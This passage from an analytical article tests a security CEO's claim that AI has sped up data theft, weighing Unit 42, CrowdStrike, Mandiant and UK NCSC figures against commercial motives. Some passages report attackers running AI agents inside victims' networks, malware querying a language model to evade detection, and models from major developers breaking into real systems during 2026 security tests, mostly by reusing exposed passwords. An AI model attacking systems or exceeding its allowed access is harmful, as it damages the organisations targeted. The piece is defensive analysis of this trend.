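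The timing supports the AI explanation better. The first quartile fell from just under 15 hours in 2021 to 4.75 in 2024, or by roughly a third each year. At that rate it would have reached about 3.2 hours in 2025, but it fell to 1.2. Something seems to have changed that year, which is when Unit 42 says attackers began to use AI routinely. If the attackers who adopted AI were mostly those who were already quick, the fastest quarter would speed up first while the median stayed at two days.

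AI therefore probably explains some of the fall in 2025 and little of the fall before 2023, but Unit 42's figures do not show how much. Its figures for 2026 should be a better test, because investigators repeatedly saw AI agents working inside victims' networks that year. If agents are making ordinary intrusions faster, the median should start to fall.

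## Do outside data and other experts bear him out?

Other security companies also report that attackers are getting faster, but each company times a different part of the break-in. They disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

### What other companies measure

CrowdStrike, a rival of Palo Alto Networks, measures breakout time, which ends when the attacker first moves to another machine. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, which it called a 65 per cent increase in speed. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so the time fell by about 40 per cent. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data within four minutes of getting in.

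Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google-owned Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

Kutscher's explanation does not involve AI. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's preferred malware straight away, so the partner can start work as soon as it connects. Mandiant adds that these groups increasingly work together directly instead of trading access on underground markets. In 2022, the groups that broke in presumably spent much of the eight hours finding a buyer.

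The table compares these measures with Unit 42's time to exfiltration and Mandiant's dwell time.

| Measure | Clock stops when | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time (median) | a second criminal group takes over | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Breakout time (average) | the attacker moves to another machine | about 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration (first quartile) | data theft | 285 minutes (2024) | 72 minutes |
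| Time to exfiltration (median) | data theft | about 2 days (2024) | 2 days |
| Dwell time (median) | the victim notices | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |

The three companies agree that some criminals now get through the early part of an attack much faster. That supports Arora's general claim but cannot confirm his fourfold figure. CrowdStrike's average breakout became about 19 minutes shorter, while Unit 42's first quartile fell by 213 minutes. Even if both companies had investigated the same attacks, the 19 minutes would account for less than a tenth of that fall.

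Some of the fastest thefts have no breakout time, because a thief who downloads data from an online application may never need to move to a second machine. In its August *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

The hand-off time covers only attacks that involve two groups. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 10 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's data and 30 per cent of the ransomware operations. The measurement also ends before the second group has done anything, so a 22-second hand-off could still lead to a theft two days later. But such a fast hand-off leaves defenders almost no time between a minor alert and a serious intruder, and Kutscher advises them to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

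The dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 days to 14. This figure supports Arora's claim that victims take days to notice an attack, and partly makes up for the lack of a 2025 dwell time from Unit 42. Mandiant puts the rise down largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. The rise therefore does not show that defenders became worse at detection, and the share of investigations in which the victim's own staff first spotted the intrusion rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

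These slow cases also suggest a bias in Unit 42's figures. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Without the earlier logs, investigators cannot see how the intruder got in, so they probably cannot tell how long the theft took. If Unit 42 has the same problem, its figures will include too few slow thefts. That would make attackers look faster in every year, but would not by itself make them appear to speed up from one year to the next.

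Attackers are also quick to use new flaws. Kutscher estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the fix came out. For flaws with published working attack code, CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's publication. It expects AI to shorten these times, but says the pattern is older than frontier models. The 48 hours also do not include the time spent finding the flaw and writing the code, work that Arora said models like Mythos had sped up.

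Check Point, another security company, measures the number of attacks rather than their speed. Lichtenberg cites its figure of 2,803 attacks a week on the average organisation in September 2026, up 48 per cent in a year. *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) gives an average of 2,550 for October, down 9 per cent from September but up 32 per cent from a year earlier. The yearly rise fits Arora's remark that there are more attacks than ever.

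### Disagreement about AI

CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI. It also reports that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89 per cent in 2025. That figure appears to count activity by groups known to use AI, whether or not AI sped up their attacks. A group that uses a model to write phishing emails, for example, might break out at the same speed as before.

Google has been more cautious, at least in its research. In early 2025 it thought attackers used AI mainly to be more productive. Its *M-Trends 2026* report describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run, to avoid detection. It also describes a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files. Kutscher still writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and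 blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions.

Google's executives were less careful with the same data. Godfrey (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, gives the 22-second figure in a passage about AI agents accelerating intrusions, without mentioning the malware that criminals install in advance. SiliconANGLE's *AI vs. AI* (2026) uses it to introduce Francis deSouza's argument that people alone cannot defend against an AI attack. DeSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, may be right, but the hand-off time is poor evidence for his argument. It is a good reason to respond quickly, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

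### What the British government has seen

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sells no security products, but it does have its own programme to promote, a planned national network of defensive AI agents called Cyber Shield. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase.

The NCSC's account changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since the summer, but in September nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In early November, when the agency published its annual review, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen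 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These statements are compatible, because the attackers were using AI on old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents' advantage was that they were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

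The NCSC's account is the best support for Arora from outside the industry, and it matches his view of the direction of change. But it describes the gain in speed only in general terms, so it cannot be used to check Unit 42's times. It also concerns late 2026, a year after the period in which Unit 42 found the fourfold change.

The NCSC went further on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. The test result supports Arora's claim that the newest models are very capable hackers, though it did not involve a real attack.

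The agency is more sceptical about his remedy. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often has no clear signal of success, and it acts on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

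Arora acknowledges this risk too, but his answer is better data and AI that supervises other AI. Chismon concluded that agents are not ready to be relied on, and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security "the traditional way". He suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. Google's best evidence that AI speeds up defence also comes from a fairly low-risk job, investigating alerts, which an agent can do without the power to block anything. Godfrey reports that early users of such an agent cut the time for complex alerts from two hours to between 15 and 30 minutes.

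### How the press and the industry reacted

Some trade coverage made the 72 minutes sound typical. The headline *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes* (Salivio, 2026) has no qualification, although the article's first sentence limits the figure to "the fastest intrusions". *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) correctly gives 72 minutes as the threshold for the fastest 25 per cent, but describes the faster attacks as "driven by" attackers' routine use of AI, which Unit 42's figures do not establish.

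Several security executives agreed that the problem is urgent. Sean Malone, the security chief of BeyondTrust, told Sivesind that "speed is the gut punch", because a theft that takes about an hour leaves no time to pass work between teams or wait in a ticket queue. He wanted companies to automate their first 30 minutes of response. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck said that attackers now use AI to find weak points in a company's login systems in minutes, which used to take days or weeks. In October, Steve Wallin of IBM argued that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks made resilience and recovery more urgent (Townsend, 2026, *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*).

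All of them work for companies that sell security products or services, and their advice tends to match what their employers sell. BeyondTrust and Keeper Security, for example, sell tools for controlling passwords and access, and their security chiefs both stressed stolen logins and excessive permissions. They may well be right, since Unit 42 found the same weaknesses in most of its cases, but their comments are not independent evidence that attacks have become faster.

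Other coverage drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same report. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) argued that weak authentication, poor visibility and misconfigured systems do more harm than fast attackers or AI. ITPro's *Vast majority of breaches enabled by preventable gaps, identity weaknesses* also led with preventable errors. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had already said in June that far too many significant incidents were possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

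These critics can accept that attackers are faster. Horne argued in November that companies had tolerated old weaknesses for years, and that AI now lets attackers find and exploit them on a huge scale. On this view, faster attacks make basic security more important. Some AI developers demonstrated this by accident in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Most of the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

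Arora and the NCSC differ mainly on where companies should put their security money. Arora wants them to move it from prevention to detection and response. The NCSC says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that companies should finish that work first. But its finding that AI agents are noisy supports Arora's case for detection, because a company that watches its systems closely should have a good chance of catching them.

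### The commercial interest

Palo Alto Networks sells the fast detection that Arora recommends, and he acknowledges that fear is good for sales. He said in December that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic kept showing how dangerous AI is for cybersecurity, and that as a result "business is great for us". In the quarter to 31 October 2026, the company's revenue rose 39 per cent from a year earlier to $3.44 billion, and the annual recurring revenue from its newer security products rose 66 per cent to $9.73 billion. When the company raised its forecast for the year, Arora credited customers who wanted protection from "an unprecedented threat environment". Revenue can also grow through acquisitions and higher prices, so these figures do not show how much of the growth came from worry about AI.

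CSO Online noted that Palo Alto Networks launched a new managed version of XSIAM in the same week as the 2026 report. It said security chiefs have heard this message before, since there is always an old system to replace and a newer one to buy. It added that even an advanced security operations centre can run short of skilled staff and money.

This is a good reason to check Arora's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Unit 42's investigators see evidence that victims rarely show to outsiders. Unit 42 also published the two-day median, the finding that most breaches were preventable, and the remark that attackers were still early in adopting AI, all of which a company that only wanted to frighten its customers could have left out. Most of the selectivity is in the headlines and Arora's speeches.

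CrowdStrike and Google also sell AI-based defence, so their agreement that the problem is urgent is weaker evidence than the data they publish. Mandiant's refusal to blame AI for the breaches of 2025 is more persuasive, because it weakens Google's sales argument. But Google also develops AI models, so it may not want AI blamed for break-ins.

### Are attackers or defenders ahead?

In August 2026, Unit 42 warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, as Kapko reported. Sam Rubin called it "a generational shift in cybersecurity" and said that organisations were badly equipped to detect and respond to attacks at machine speed. Less than four months later, Arora said he thought the defenders were winning.

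Both can be right, because Unit 42 was describing what attackers can do, while Arora was describing how most attacks end. Ransomware in the third quarter of 2026 fits both descriptions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that the number of victims reached a record 2,830, while a smaller share of them paid.

However, attackers still have the stolen data of a victim that refuses to pay, and the victim may recover slowly. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now target backups and the systems needed for recovery, which leaves victims to choose between paying and rebuilding.

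Arora also counts motives instead of attacks. Things may go back to normal for two of his three kinds of attacker, but he doesn't account for how often each kind attacks or how much damage it does. For some victims the third kind could matter most. According to RUSI, the head of the NCSC attributed 75 per cent of cyber attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, though many state hackers want to spy rather than cause chaos. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) supports one of Arora's assumptions, predicting that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But attackers with the same goals will still do more harm if they succeed more often.

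If "winning" means stopping intruders before they steal anything, the two verdicts conflict. Rubin said in August that organisations could not respond fast enough, and Arora's argument in December did not rely on them having got faster. NCSC reports from the intervening months suggest that attackers gained ground.

Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, but the NCSC predicts in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor and change them. It warns that they will have to invest to realise that advantage. Arora's claim was about the present, and for now the NCSC's evidence is closer to Unit 42's verdict than to his.
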